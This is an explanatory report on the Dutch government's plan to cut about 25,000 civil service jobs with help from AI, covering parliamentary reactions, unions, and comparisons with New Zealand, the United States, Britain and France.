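UWV already does hardly any reassessments of people on disability benefits, and the waiting time has reached 90 weeks, according to a news report that Joop cites. During that time, people whose health has worsened may have to live on too low a benefit, while people who have recovered may receive too much. UWV has also started reviewing the cases of 52,000 sick people who may have received the wrong benefit. Like the work for victims of the childcare benefits scandal, this review needs staff who could otherwise handle new applications.

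There is less evidence about the inspectorates. Kram and Box cite a report by radio station BNR that the labour inspectorate cannot manage even its most basic tasks, and a September 2026 warning from the union FNV about inspectors in slaughterhouses. Unions have a reason to stress shortages, and the inspectorates as a group grew by 6.3 per cent in 2025. But some shortages are easier to notice than others. A slaughterhouse cannot legally sell meat until it has passed inspection, so the company notices at once when there are too few inspectors. If the labour inspectorate visits fewer farms and building sites, exploited workers may remain undiscovered.

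Rijkswaterstaat, which manages the motorways and main waterways, has warned of more disruption for drivers because it lacks money. Road maintenance is programme spending, not staff costs, so the warning alone does not show that the agency has too few employees. However, Van der Meer included Rijkswaterstaat in his examples of staff shortages. If it loses the engineers who plan repairs and supervise builders, a larger maintenance budget alone will not get the work done.

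### Fewer policy evaluations

Van der Burg wants to cut policy evaluations from about 400 a year to 10 or 20, according to Kram and Box. They assume each evaluation costs €100,000, which puts the total at €40 million a year. Cutting them to 20 would save €38 million, about 1 per cent of the €3.5 billion.

A single evaluation can be worth more than that. Kram and Box give the example of the "jubelton", a tax exemption that let people give about €100,000 to somebody buying a home. The research bureau SEO evaluated the exemption, and the government later abolished it. Abolishing it brings in €164 million a year, four times the cost of all 400 evaluations.

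The example is a favourable one, since most evaluations do not end a scheme and some probably change nothing. Even in this case, politicians might have abolished the exemption without the study, because it already had many critics. Nobody has published how much money the 400 evaluations save in a typical year, so their average benefit is unknown.

But 20 evaluations a year is very few, as ministries now carry out about 400. Ministers have to examine each area of policy every four to seven years. Ministries could make up for some of the lost evaluations by studying several schemes together, though a broad study may miss a small scheme that does not work. To cut the number this far, the cabinet would probably also have to relax the rules that require evaluations.

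An evaluation of the Open Government Act's effects and efficiency is due by 1 May 2027. The Ministerie van BZK wrote in May that the government could decide on further measures once it had the results. By October, Van der Burg already wanted to tighten the act. If he waits for the evaluation, he will have better evidence on which requests take officials the most time.

### Do simpler rules remove the work?

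The cabinet responds to worries about services mainly by arguing that simpler rules will leave officials with less to do. Abolishing the jubelton is a useful test of this claim because it removed an exception from the gift tax.

The recipient had to be between 18 and 40 and spend the money on a home, for example to buy it or pay off the mortgage. Officials had to be able to check this, and helpline staff had to explain it. New gifts no longer require that work, and parents no longer have to find out whether they meet the conditions.

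The staff saving is probably small, however. Other one-off exemptions for gifts from parents remain, and people who receive a large gift still have to file a return. Officials also had to keep checking older gifts for some time after the exemption ended. The government has published a figure for the extra revenue but not for the hours saved, so even this fairly clear case can't be used to estimate how many such rules would have to be abolished to make 25,000 jobs unnecessary.

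The change also hurt people who had counted on a tax-free gift and now pay tax on it. They were mostly from families with money to give away, whereas removing an exception from a disability benefit could hurt people who have very little.

Agencies can also improve services without changing the rules. The Ministerie van BZK reported that ministries received 7 per cent more requests under the Open Government Act in 2025, yet the share they answered on time rose by more than 10 percentage points. It attributed the improvement to heavy investment in better record-keeping and faster procedures. Ministries still answered many requests too late, and they had more staff than in 2024.

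## How have parliament, unions and the public in the Netherlands reacted?

Most parties in the lower house want a more efficient government with fewer rules, and some opposition MPs also want officials to use AI. They object that Van der Burg has said how many jobs will go but not what work will stop. PRO, DENK and 50PLUS fear that the executive agencies will suffer. The cabinet has no majority in either house, and the parties that could give it one want different things. The trade union FNV has warned of staff shortages, and several experts doubt that the plan will work.

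### The debate of 3 November

MPs debated the October letter on 3 November, eight days after Van der Burg sent it. Mohammed Mohandis of PRO, the left-wing party that grew out of GroenLinks and the Labour Party, compared it to "een lege huls" (an empty shell) because it only gave a number, Dagblad010 reported. He said it did not even begin to make a clear choice. 50PLUS, a party for older voters, and the SGP agreed with him.

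Besides a number, the letter includes a norm for office space and a schedule for the savings. But Mohandis is right about the work that will stop, which matters most to people who depend on a government service.

Arend Kisteman of the VVD defended the plan because of its firm target, but André Flach of the SGP doubted that a number alone would change anything.

PRO and DENK also feared cuts at the agencies that carry out policy. Renilde Huizenga of the coalition party D66 was less worried. She argued that simpler procedures could make room for the "menselijke maat" (human touch), a phrase Dutch politicians often use for treating people as individuals. Stephan van Baarle of DENK replied that the cabinet seemed to be taking an enormous wrecking ball to government without considering the effect on people.

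Huizenga's argument holds only if simpler procedures save more working hours than the job cuts remove. For example, if an agency saves 100,000 hours a year and cuts jobs worth 60,000, officials have 40,000 hours left for people with complicated problems. The cabinet has set the size of the cut before it knows how much time it can save, so it is too early to tell whether she or Van Baarle is right.

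### The motions of 5 November

Two days later, MPs submitted several motions on the interior ministry's 2027 budget. The motions were not binding, but they were more specific than the speeches.

MPs Mohandis and Jan Struijs, the leader of 50PLUS, criticised the cabinet in *Kamerstuk 37020-VII, nr. 21* (2026) for budgeting for a large cut without a clear plan. They feared that the cut would mainly affect organisations such as the tax administration, the health inspectorate IGJ and the CAK, which collects patients' contributions to long-term care. They asked the cabinet to ensure that inspectorates and agencies that help people in difficulty could still do their work properly.

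This request would leave the cabinet a lot of freedom because the MPs did not propose a maximum waiting time or any other standard. A minister could cut an agency's staff and argue that the agency still worked properly. The CAK, like UWV, is an independent body, so the central government count probably leaves out its staff too.

In a 2026 motion (*Kamerstuk 37020-VII, nr. 28*), MPs Mohandis, Van Baarle and Sandra Beckerman (Socialist Party, SP) asked the cabinet to protect compensation for victims of the childcare benefits scandal and the repair operation in Groningen. They noted that the house had already adopted a motion by Ergin stating that cuts to the civil service must not endanger this work. The coalition has exempted the costs of earthquake damage in Groningen but not the compensation for parents affected by the scandal, so the new motion would matter most for those parents.

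Mirjam Bikker, who leads the Christian party ChristenUnie, addressed one reason earlier cuts failed (Bikker, 2026, *Kamerstuk 37020-VII, nr. 34*). She argued that MPs lose sight of the aim when they pass bills with a large effect on the civil service without discussing that effect, and gave box 3, the tax on savings and investments, as an example. She asked the government to tell the house explicitly when a plan has such consequences.

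Her proposal could help the cabinet reach its target, because MPs would know before they voted how many extra officials a bill would require. A bill requiring 300, for example, would add more than a tenth of the 2,800 jobs that central government has to cut in an average year.

MPs from the coalition parties chose less controversial subjects. Huizenga and Boelsma-Hoekstra (2026), of D66 and CDA, wanted a targeted plan to reduce paperwork for citizens (*Kamerstuk 37020-VII, nr. 22*). Kisteman (2026) asked for a plan to let civil servants retrain as teachers if they wish (*Kamerstuk 37020-VII, nr. 24*). Each official who switched would no longer count as central government staff and would do work the country needs. Retraining takes time and does not suit everybody, so probably few would switch compared with the 25,000 jobs to be cut.

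Beckerman (2026) asked in *Kamerstuk 37020-VII, nr. 36* for a plan to reduce spending on contractors and consultants to the Roemer norm of 10 per cent, a goal the SP shares with the cabinet.

### The debate of 1 December

Four weeks later, a broad majority of MPs wanted a "slagvaardige overheid" (literally a "ready for battle" government), but they could not agree on what that was, and several said the term was unclear, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kamer wil efficiëntere overheid, maar wat betekent dat?* (2026). Henk Vermeer of the farmers' party BBB asked whether it was a contradiction in terms, and Flach found "slagvaardig" too military. In October, Van Trigt had defined it more plainly as doing more with fewer people, fewer contractors and less money.

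Mohandis asked Van der Burg what the government would stop doing once it had fewer civil servants. He may not get a full answer until the spring memorandum, which is due to include the details of the cuts.

Van der Burg told MPs that he wanted to achieve "the maximum". Dagblad010 reported him as saying that anyone who sets twenty targets and meets them all should have set better ones. One of his targets is to scrap or simplify 750 rules by the end of 2027.

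This attitude is reasonable for the target of scrapping 750 rules, since scrapping only 700 would do little harm. It is less reasonable for the savings, because ministries lose the money even if the simpler rules come late. Van der Burg's remark also weakens Kisteman's case for the plan, because MPs have less reason to trust the figure of 25,000 job cuts if the state secretary expects to miss some of his targets.

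### Where the parties agree and where they divide

Most parties want to scrap rules, but they want to help different groups. Struijs said the government should trust entrepreneurs and carry out fewer checks. Flach wanted to cut back the rules that have built up for employees, though not blindly. Huizenga and Boelsma-Hoekstra put citizens first.

Politicians asked for many of the existing exceptions to the rules. Tom Lash of De Correspondent told NPO Radio 1 that executive agencies had two and a half times more rules than twenty years earlier, and 88 per cent more exceptions.

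If companies no longer have to keep a record that nobody in government reads, they save time but officials do not. Fewer inspections would save officials time directly, but Struijs and Mohandis had asked the cabinet to make sure that inspectorates could still enforce the rules. Both are possible if inspectors visit reliable companies less often and concentrate on the others.

The three opposition parties that most want to protect the agencies are fairly positive about AI. Struijs thinks the government should use it to reduce officials' workload. Mohandis and Van Baarle agree, as long as people do not lose contact with the government.

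The cabinet, however, wants AI to help it cut jobs, and time saved by AI can't be used both to cut jobs and to lighten workloads. If AI saves each official four hours in a 36-hour week, an agency can either lighten the workload of nine officials or do without one of them.

The condition about contact could limit one of the two uses of AI that Van der Burg has named, which is replacing some telephone lines with chatbots. An agency could offer a chatbot and still let callers speak to a person, but it would then have to keep some of its telephone staff.

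### Does the cabinet have the votes?

The coalition needs at least ten more votes in the lower house. The table shows the seats each party won in October 2025 and what its MPs have asked for on this subject. Some MPs have since changed groups.

| Party | Seats won | What its MPs asked for |
|---|---|---|
| PVV | 26 | A plan for far fewer civil servants |
| PRO | 20 | Clarity about the work that will stop; protection for executive agencies and inspectorates |
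| JA21 | 9 | Guidance on privacy law, so that ministries hesitate less |
| SGP | 3 | Fewer rules; half as many jobs at advisory bodies |
| ChristenUnie | 3 | A warning when a plan affects the civil service |
| DENK | 3 | Protection for the repair operations |
| SP | 3 | The same protection; fewer contractors |
| 50PLUS | 2 | AI to reduce the workload; protection for agencies and inspectorates |

PRO alone could give the cabinet its majority, while JA21's nine seats would leave the coalition one vote short. In return for its support, PRO would probably want to limit the cuts at the executive agencies, which have most of the jobs, so the cabinet would have to find much of the money elsewhere.

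The coalition itself may be hard to keep together, as the vote of 12 November on advisory bodies shows. The VVD supported the motion to halve these bodies' tasks and jobs, while its partners opposed it. The 71 votes in favour equal the combined seats that the VVD, PVV, JA21, FVD, BBB and SGP won at the election, so the house probably divided between left and right. A deal with PRO could be difficult for the VVD, and a deal with the PVV could be difficult for D66.

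The lower house had adopted at least three motions that bear on the plan before the October letter. In June it supported two motions for fewer civil servants. It had already limited where the cabinet could cut by adopting Ergin's motion. MPs can therefore hold Van der Burg to both the reduction and the protection of the repair operations.

The cabinet's position is weaker in the Senate, which can reject a budget but not change it. The governing parties, D66, VVD and CDA, won 21 of its 75 seats in 2023. The two parties behind PRO won 14, so the cabinet would still be three seats short of a majority with their support. Provincial councillors will elect a new Senate in spring 2027, around the time the spring memorandum is due, so different senators may vote on the detailed cuts.

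A new cabinet could also change the savings before then. On 10 November the lower house voted on a motion of no confidence in the current cabinet and on another that linked its resignation to the 2027 tax plan, according to Kamerstem's *Moties en stemmingen*. The cabinet was still in office in December.

### Written questions

On 5 November, Moorman and four other PRO MPs also sent the education ministry written questions about the reported 30 per cent cut and its effect on the ministry's executive work. That work includes student grants and loans, which the agency DUO handles.

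Ministers normally have three weeks to answer questions from members of parliament. On 30 November, education minister Rianne Letschert and her state secretary, Judith Tielen, wrote that they needed more time to answer carefully and completely (Letschert and Tielen, 2026, *Uitstel beantwoording vragen van de leden Moorman, Abdi, Tseggai, Westerveld en Mohandis*). They promised the answers by 17 December.

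Letschert can explain how much the budget falls, but she may not yet know which jobs will go. The delay does not mean the figure is wrong or that the ministry is hiding something. Her answer would be most useful if it separated the Jetten cabinet's cuts from earlier cuts and from temporary funding that is ending, because NRC's percentage combines all three.

50PLUS also asked questions about the tax administration, and FVD asked about the office norm. Van der Burg answered FVD's questions after 16 days, on 26 November (*Antwoord op vragen van het lid Van Houwelingen*, 2026).

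### Unions and works councils

FNV, the largest Dutch trade union federation, had warned in September about slaughterhouse inspections, and its policy adviser Kram has criticised the pay freeze. Both objections concern work the cabinet has not said it will end.

The union federations FNV, CNV, Ambtenarencentrum and CMHF negotiate the collective agreement for central government. They cannot stop the cabinet from lowering a ministry's budget, but they can bargain over what happens to the staff, for example how long a ministry must help somebody find other work before dismissing them. Better terms for employees would delay the savings.

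Works councils, which employees elect, will become more important once ministries have detailed plans. Dutch law requires an employer to ask its works council for advice before a major reorganisation or the introduction of important new technology, which could include a large AI system. In government, the council's right to advise on political decisions about public tasks covers only their effects on staff. If the cabinet decided to end a subsidy scheme, for instance, the council could not challenge that decision, but it could advise on what should happen to the staff who ran it.

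### Commentators, listeners and municipalities

Van der Burg had promised not to wield a chainsaw, Argentine president Javier Milei's symbol of government cuts. *Tuinieren met staatssecretaris Van der Burg* (2026), a column on the political information site Parlement.com, nonetheless described his letter as drastic. Emeritus professor Frits van der Meer told EenVandaag that the plan sounded good but would not necessarily work. Joop's headline put the plan for a less transparent government ahead of the job cuts.

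NPO Radio 1 discussed the plan with listeners on the morning of 26 October, using the proposition that cutting the civil service is easier said than done. Even supporters of the cuts could agree with that, so agreement would be weak evidence of whether the public supports the plan.

The station quoted a few listeners, who had different objections. One rejected the cuts altogether as "VVD-retoriek" (VVD rhetoric). Another wanted the know-alls from outside, presumably consultants, to leave first, which is close to what Beckerman asked for in parliament. Jasper Graaff, the former tax official, said the fall in tax audits was already leaving billions uncollected. A handful of listeners who chose to respond cannot represent the Dutch public.

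One listener, who works for a municipality, was not against fewer rules but complained that those at the top often change their minds. This is a practical objection to rapid simplification, because municipalities carry out many national rules and must adapt their software, forms and staff training each time one changes, even if the new rule is simpler.

Municipalities also have a financial interest in how the cabinet cuts jobs. Their employees don't count as central government staff, so moving tasks to them would help the cabinet reach 25,000 without reducing the amount of public work. If the cabinet moved a task that needs 500 officials, municipalities might have to hire just as many and would want the money to pay them.

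## How does the plan compare with what other governments are doing?

The Dutch plan is among the largest job cuts that a government has linked to AI, but New Zealand wants to cut almost the same share of its staff in about a third of the time. The United States cut far more jobs in 2025, largely by paying people to resign. Britain's latest savings programme includes no separate figure for AI, and France has ruled out using AI to replace civil servants.

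### Is it the most ambitious plan?

Bloomberg described the Dutch plan as perhaps the most ambitious yet to reduce a state's payroll with technology, in an analysis that The Straits Times published the day after the October letter. Only two other countries offer job figures that are worth comparing:

| | Netherlands | New Zealand | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs cut | 25,000 (estimate) | About 8,900 (target) | 216,000 to 256,000 (result) |
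| Share of staff | 16% | 14% | Roughly 9% to 11% |
| Period | 2027 to 2035 | Mid-2026 to mid-2029 | 2025 |
| Average share per year | 1.7% | 4.6% | Roughly 9% to 11% |
| Main exemptions | Police, defence, courts, prisons | Police, armed forces, teachers, health staff | Military, immigration enforcement, national security |
| Role of AI | One of several means; goals due in early 2027 | "A basic expectation for all public entities" | Not one of the main methods |

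The American percentages assume a civilian workforce of about 2.3 million before the cuts.

The Dutch cut is the largest of the three as a share of staff, but the slowest. New Zealand would have to cut almost 3,000 full-time jobs a year, slightly more than the Dutch average of 2,800, from a workforce only 40 per cent as large. Even if the Dutch cuts follow the same timetable as the savings and reach 4,400 jobs a year until 2030, the annual rate would be 2.7 per cent of staff, well below New Zealand's.

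The plan is harder to rank on technology, the subject of Bloomberg's claim, because the cabinet has not decided how many jobs AI should make unnecessary. The savings that De Telegraaf's sources linked to AI would equal only about 4 per cent of central government's jobs. New Zealand's ministers also gave a single total for digitisation, mergers and natural departures. Bloomberg's judgement is defensible if it refers to the number of jobs in a plan that relies partly on AI, but New Zealand's plan is clearly more ambitious in its speed.

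### New Zealand's cap

On 19 May 2026, New Zealand's finance minister, Nicola Willis, announced a plan to reduce the core public service to at most 55,000 full-time jobs by mid-2029, about 8,700 fewer than in December 2025. The government's chief digital officer would oversee moving payroll, case management and other systems to the cloud and would make AI a standard part of every agency's work, according to 1News' *Thousands of public service jobs to go, major Govt shake-up announced* (2026).

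Both countries' public services had grown by similar proportions. New Zealand's grew from about 47,000 people in 2017 to more than 65,000 in 2023, Willis and her colleague Paul Goldsmith wrote in the National Party's *Public service to be overhauled* (2026). That is an increase of 38 per cent, compared with 41 per cent in the Netherlands between 2018 and 2025.

Willis chose 55,000 because it is about 1 per cent of the population. She told interest.co.nz, in *Public Service transformation*, that the public service had been at or below that level in 22 of the past 33 years. New Zealand set a firm number of jobs, whereas the Dutch cabinet set an amount of money and estimated the number of jobs from it. But both governments chose their targets before deciding which work would end. A country's population is a poor guide to how many officials it needs, because new laws can add work even when the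 population stays the same.

New Zealand is also cutting agency budgets. Most agencies lose 2 per cent of their operating budget in the first year and 5 per cent in each of the next two, or nearly 12 per cent in total. Willis expected to save NZ$2.4 billion over four years and planned to spend it on health, schools, infrastructure, defence and the police.

Mergers play a larger role in New Zealand's plan than in the Dutch one. New Zealand has 39 departments and ministries with their own budget lines, against about 12 in Finland by Willis's count. One new ministry combines housing, transport and the environment. Van der Burg mainly wants ministries to share IT systems, offices and purchasing, which is less disruptive but leaves each minister in charge of a separate organisation.

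The exemptions create the same problem in both countries. New Zealand exempts its prison service, its children's ministry and the ministries of Health, Justice and Defence from the budget savings, but their staff appear to count towards the 55,000. If those organisations keep all their staff, the others will have to cut more than 14 per cent.

The target has already become harder to reach. By the end of June 2026 the workforce had risen to 63,912 full-time jobs, so agencies would have to cut 8,912. According to Tilo (2026), in *NZ public service chiefs told to model 15% staff cuts*, they would also have to make room for about 2,400 new jobs from recent budget decisions, which brings the cut in existing jobs to more than 11,000, or almost 18 per cent. Tilo also reports two warnings from cabinet papers, that savings from AI could be slow to arrive and that a tight cap could lead agencies to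 hire more contractors. The Dutch government's experience with earlier savings targets supports the second warning.

*Hot off the Press on the SIZE of the Public Service* (Poole, 2026), a post on the political blog Kiwiblog, used the official staff data to criticise both sides of New Zealand politics. The public service was only 0.5 per cent smaller in June 2026 than when the coalition took office in 2023, and 2 per cent larger than a year earlier. Spending on consultants had risen by 7.2 per cent in a year, to NZ$655 million. These figures show that an earlier promise of restraint had achieved little. They are not evidence that Willis's plan has failed, because most of the period came before she announced it.

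New Zealand's Labour leader, Chris Hipkins, was open to mergers and better technology but rejected the target, saying the government could not cut that many people without reducing front-line services (rova, *Thousands of jobs to go as govt overhauls public service*). *The push for a smaller public service*, by three researchers at Victoria University of Wellington (Allen, Boston and Macaulay, 2026), describes the reforms as a bet that AI can help offset the job cuts and says it is far from certain that taxpayers would get better value.

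### Did New Zealand's plan survive the election?

New Zealand voted on 7 November 2026, and by early December nobody had confirmed or cancelled its plan. The governing parties, National, ACT and New Zealand First, won 65 of the 130 seats, one short of a majority. They need the centrist Opportunity Party's support to stay in power, according to NEWS WIRE's *Winston Peters stays silent as coalition talks with Opportunity begin* (2026). Andrew Geddis, a law professor quoted there, did not expect a deal before Christmas.

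Willis's plan has a fair chance if the talks succeed. Three of the four parties were in government when Willis announced it, and Labour accepts that it cannot enter government. The Opportunity Party's *Our Bottom Lines for 2026* (2026) sets five conditions for supporting a government, on prices, political donations, health, fishing and climate, and none concerns the number of public servants. The party also wants more money for health care, and Willis had planned to spend part of the savings on that.

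But New Zealand First and Opportunity ruled each other out during the campaign, and a second election remains possible. Willis was on National's negotiating team in 2023 but is not on it this time (Chapman, 2026, *Untangling the spider's web of coalition negotiations*).

New Zealand's Public Service Commission, which oversees government departments, asked their heads to submit options by mid-November for a 15 per cent staff cut, so that the next government could decide whether to keep the target. Four days after the election, it also proposed cutting jobs at the agency that leads the government's digital work. Permanent jobs there would fall from 158 to 113, and 13 of the 14 temporary jobs would go, the public service union said in NEWS WIRE's *Public Service Commission plans to cut nearly a third of New Zealand* (2026).

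The digital agency, which was only seven months old, would stop building digital services and advise other agencies instead. This could avoid duplication if other agencies have their own technical staff, but those agencies will also have to shrink if the cap stays. The Netherlands, by contrast, is setting up a Dutch Digital Service with its own developers.

### The United States

The US government lost more employees in 2025 than Dutch central government employs. President Donald Trump's administration restricted hiring, dismissed staff and offered many others a deal to leave. This was part of a drive by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which the businessman Elon Musk led in its first months. Employees who agreed to resign or retire by 30 September 2025 could stop working and keep their salary until they left, according to *Agency Workforce Changes* by the Government Accountability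 Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress.

None of these methods requires AI. A resignation offer removes an employee whether or not software can take over the work, so the American cuts are weak evidence of what AI can do. They are better evidence of what happens when a government cuts staff first and reorganises later.

Estimates of the net staff loss vary. beSpacific's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* puts it at 251,000 across 22 large agencies, with nearly 378,000 people leaving during the year and about 127,000 joining. Columbia Gorge News reports 256,000 from the same GAO review, while ABC News' *Federal government paid employees $9.5 billion not to work in 2025* (2026) gives roughly 216,000. The counts may cover different agencies or groups of employees. Most agencies shrank by more than 10 per cent, and several by more than 30 per cent.

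Chris Edwards of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, estimated that the reductions save about $41 billion a year, just over 2 per cent of the federal deficit. That is a substantial saving, but a full account would subtract the tax that dismissed auditors would have collected.

Jeyaretnam (2026) reports in *Thanks to DOGE, Federal Employees Got Paid Billions to Not Work* that the US government paid $6.7 billion in 2025 to people on leave under the resignation programme. About 129,000 people took the offer, so the average was around $52,000 each. By Edwards's estimate, the cuts save $6.7 billion in two months. If the employees had stayed, the government would have paid the same salaries but received work in return.

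The loss of expertise may cost more. About 3,000 Energy Department employees took the offer, and nearly a third of them were "mission-critical" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Elon Musk’s DOGE cost the Energy Department $235 million to pay workers*). At the Institute of Education Sciences, a research agency, managers had to rehire researchers and restore contracts after rushed cuts (Newhouse, 2026, *Rehired researchers, restored contracts*).

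The US federal personnel office, which manages the government's civilian workforce, lost 35 per cent of its staff between the end of 2024 and March 2026. MeriTalk reports that more than half of those who left had at least 11 years of service, and GAO warned that the losses had reduced what the office could do. The Dutch interior ministry has a similar coordinating role and faces a 36 per cent fall in its staff budget, so Van der Burg could lose the people he needs to carry out his plan. However, he has more time than the American office had and can decide which staff to keep.

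GAO also checked the tens of billions of dollars in savings that DOGE claimed on its website. *DOGE took credit for savings that never happened, watchdog finds* (Robles, 2026) reports that some of the savings never happened and that DOGE could not substantiate others. Dutch ministries could make the same mistake if they report expected savings from a new AI system before reducing any spending.

### Britain

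The British Treasury detailed £16 billion of efficiencies and savings in October 2026. According to Bloomberg, it mentioned AI in several places but did not say how much AI would save. The programme works through separate agreements with each department. *Departmental Efficiency Plans* sets out targets for the departments' day-to-day budgets. The UK government published these targets so that outsiders could check them.

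This approach addresses one criticism of the Dutch plan because each department knows its target and has a plan for meeting it. But a department can become more efficient without shrinking if it uses the savings to provide more services.

British governments have had as much trouble reducing staff as Dutch ones. The Institute for Government found that the civil service kept growing after Jeremy Hunt, then finance minister, announced an "immediate" cap on staff numbers in 2023. The think tank considers much of the growth since 2016 an understandable response to Brexit and the pandemic, but sees less reason for the continued expansion.

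The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the British government's work, lost 13 per cent of its staff in one quarter. It aims to save more than £110 million by 2028 by making better use of AI and other technology and by closing programmes it considers non-essential, according to Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office headcount drops by 13% in one quarter*. Such a rapid fall is probably due more to closed programmes and departures than to AI.

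Over the same quarter, the whole British civil service grew from 520,000 to 521,000, mostly because the tax authority hired more people. The Netherlands, by contrast, plans to cut its tax authority's budget.

Adoption of AI has been uneven too. Until the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, intervened in October 2026, the official guidance for civil servants was to use AI only when needed and to prefer smaller models, because of its environmental impact. A department that followed this advice closely would have had little chance to learn which tasks AI could take over.

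### France

France is introducing AI on a larger scale than the Netherlands but for a different purpose. The French government said in June 2026 that it would give all public sector workers an AI assistant, after a trial in which the assistant saved some time on writing and summarising. It has said that it will not accept AI that replaces civil servants or makes their contact with citizens less human.

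The promise may make staff more willing to use the assistant. Employees have a reason to hide how much time it saves them if they expect to lose their jobs as a result. The Dutch cabinet has announced the job cuts before its goals for AI, so its ministries may find it harder to learn from their staff where AI works well.

If France keeps every employee, it pays for the assistant on top of the same salaries, so the benefit has to come from faster or better services. It could still employ fewer people later by not replacing those who retire, but it could not present this as AI replacing them without breaking its promise.

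### What would the Dutch cut be in other countries?

Bloomberg calculated that the Dutch plan would be equivalent to cutting about 150,000 jobs in the United States, 75,000 in Britain and just over 50,000 in France. It warned that civil service numbers and roles are hard to compare across countries.

The British number is easy to reproduce, because 15 per cent of 500,000 civil servants is 75,000. The other two must rest on a narrower definition of the civil service. The table shows how many employees each figure implies, and what the cut would be if each country removed as many jobs per inhabitant as the Netherlands, about 1.4 per thousand:

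| Country | Bloomberg's equivalent | Workforce this implies at 15% | Same cut per inhabitant |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 150,000 | 1 million | About 470,000 |
| Britain | 75,000 | 500,000 | About 96,000 |
| France | Just over 50,000 | About 340,000 | About 96,000 |

The US federal government had more than twice as many civilian employees as the table implies, and the French state employs about 2.5 million people, including teachers. Bloomberg may have left out defence, the police and similar groups, as the Dutch cabinet does. That would be reasonable, but the result depends heavily on which groups are counted. Fifteen per cent of all 2.3 million American civilian employees would be 345,000.

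Comparing job cuts per inhabitant is also flawed, because it ignores how countries divide work between levels of government. American states and cities do much of what Dutch ministries and agencies do, so cutting 470,000 federal jobs, the same share per inhabitant as the Dutch plan, would be far more drastic.

Bloomberg added that 150,000 is around half the number of federal employees who left in 2025. This fits the personnel office's total of about 317,000 departures, which Government Executive (2026) reports. However, Bloomberg is comparing jobs that would disappear with people who left, some of whom the agencies replaced. The 150,000 is between 59 and 69 per cent of the net fall in staff. The American reduction also took one year, while the Dutch one would take nine.

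The 15 per cent is also an average. Some Dutch departments could lose as much as 60 per cent of their staff, according to Bloomberg's account of the October letter. That figure is easier to reconcile with an overall cut of 16 per cent if "departments" means units within a ministry, such as a personnel office that merges with others.

### Headlines and reactions abroad

Foreign media gave AI a larger role than the October letter does. The headline of Collins's (2026) article for the technology site TechRadar, *Netherlands to replace 25,000 government jobs with AI in efficiency drive*, attributed the whole cut to AI. *Dutch government to cut 16 percent of workforce* (Chen, 2026), on the technology site Engadget, more cautiously called the cut part of an "AI efficiency push". TVP World, the Polish broadcaster's English-language channel, used both "AI-backed" and "AI-led" for its article *Netherlands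 to cut 25,000 civil service jobs by 2035* (2026).

Bloomberg's phrase "AI-led overhaul" probably influenced some of this coverage. It appeared on the day of the letter, including in The Straits Times' *Dutch government plans to cut 25,000 jobs in AI-led overhaul* (2026). Somebody who read only the headlines could wrongly conclude that the cabinet had counted 25,000 jobs that AI can do.

Some reports in English, such as those by Darroch and Stan, were more careful.

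There is little sign so far that foreign governments or international organisations have taken a position on the plan, although Bloomberg claimed in its headline that the world was watching. Marieke Blom, the economist Bloomberg quoted on the plan itself, works for a Dutch bank. She doubted that the cabinet would meet its targets, because earlier Dutch governments had cut civil servants and later hired more.

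Bloomberg also pointed out that British politicians worry about relying on American cloud companies. Britain's £330 million contract with the American software company Palantir for health service data has become increasingly controversial.
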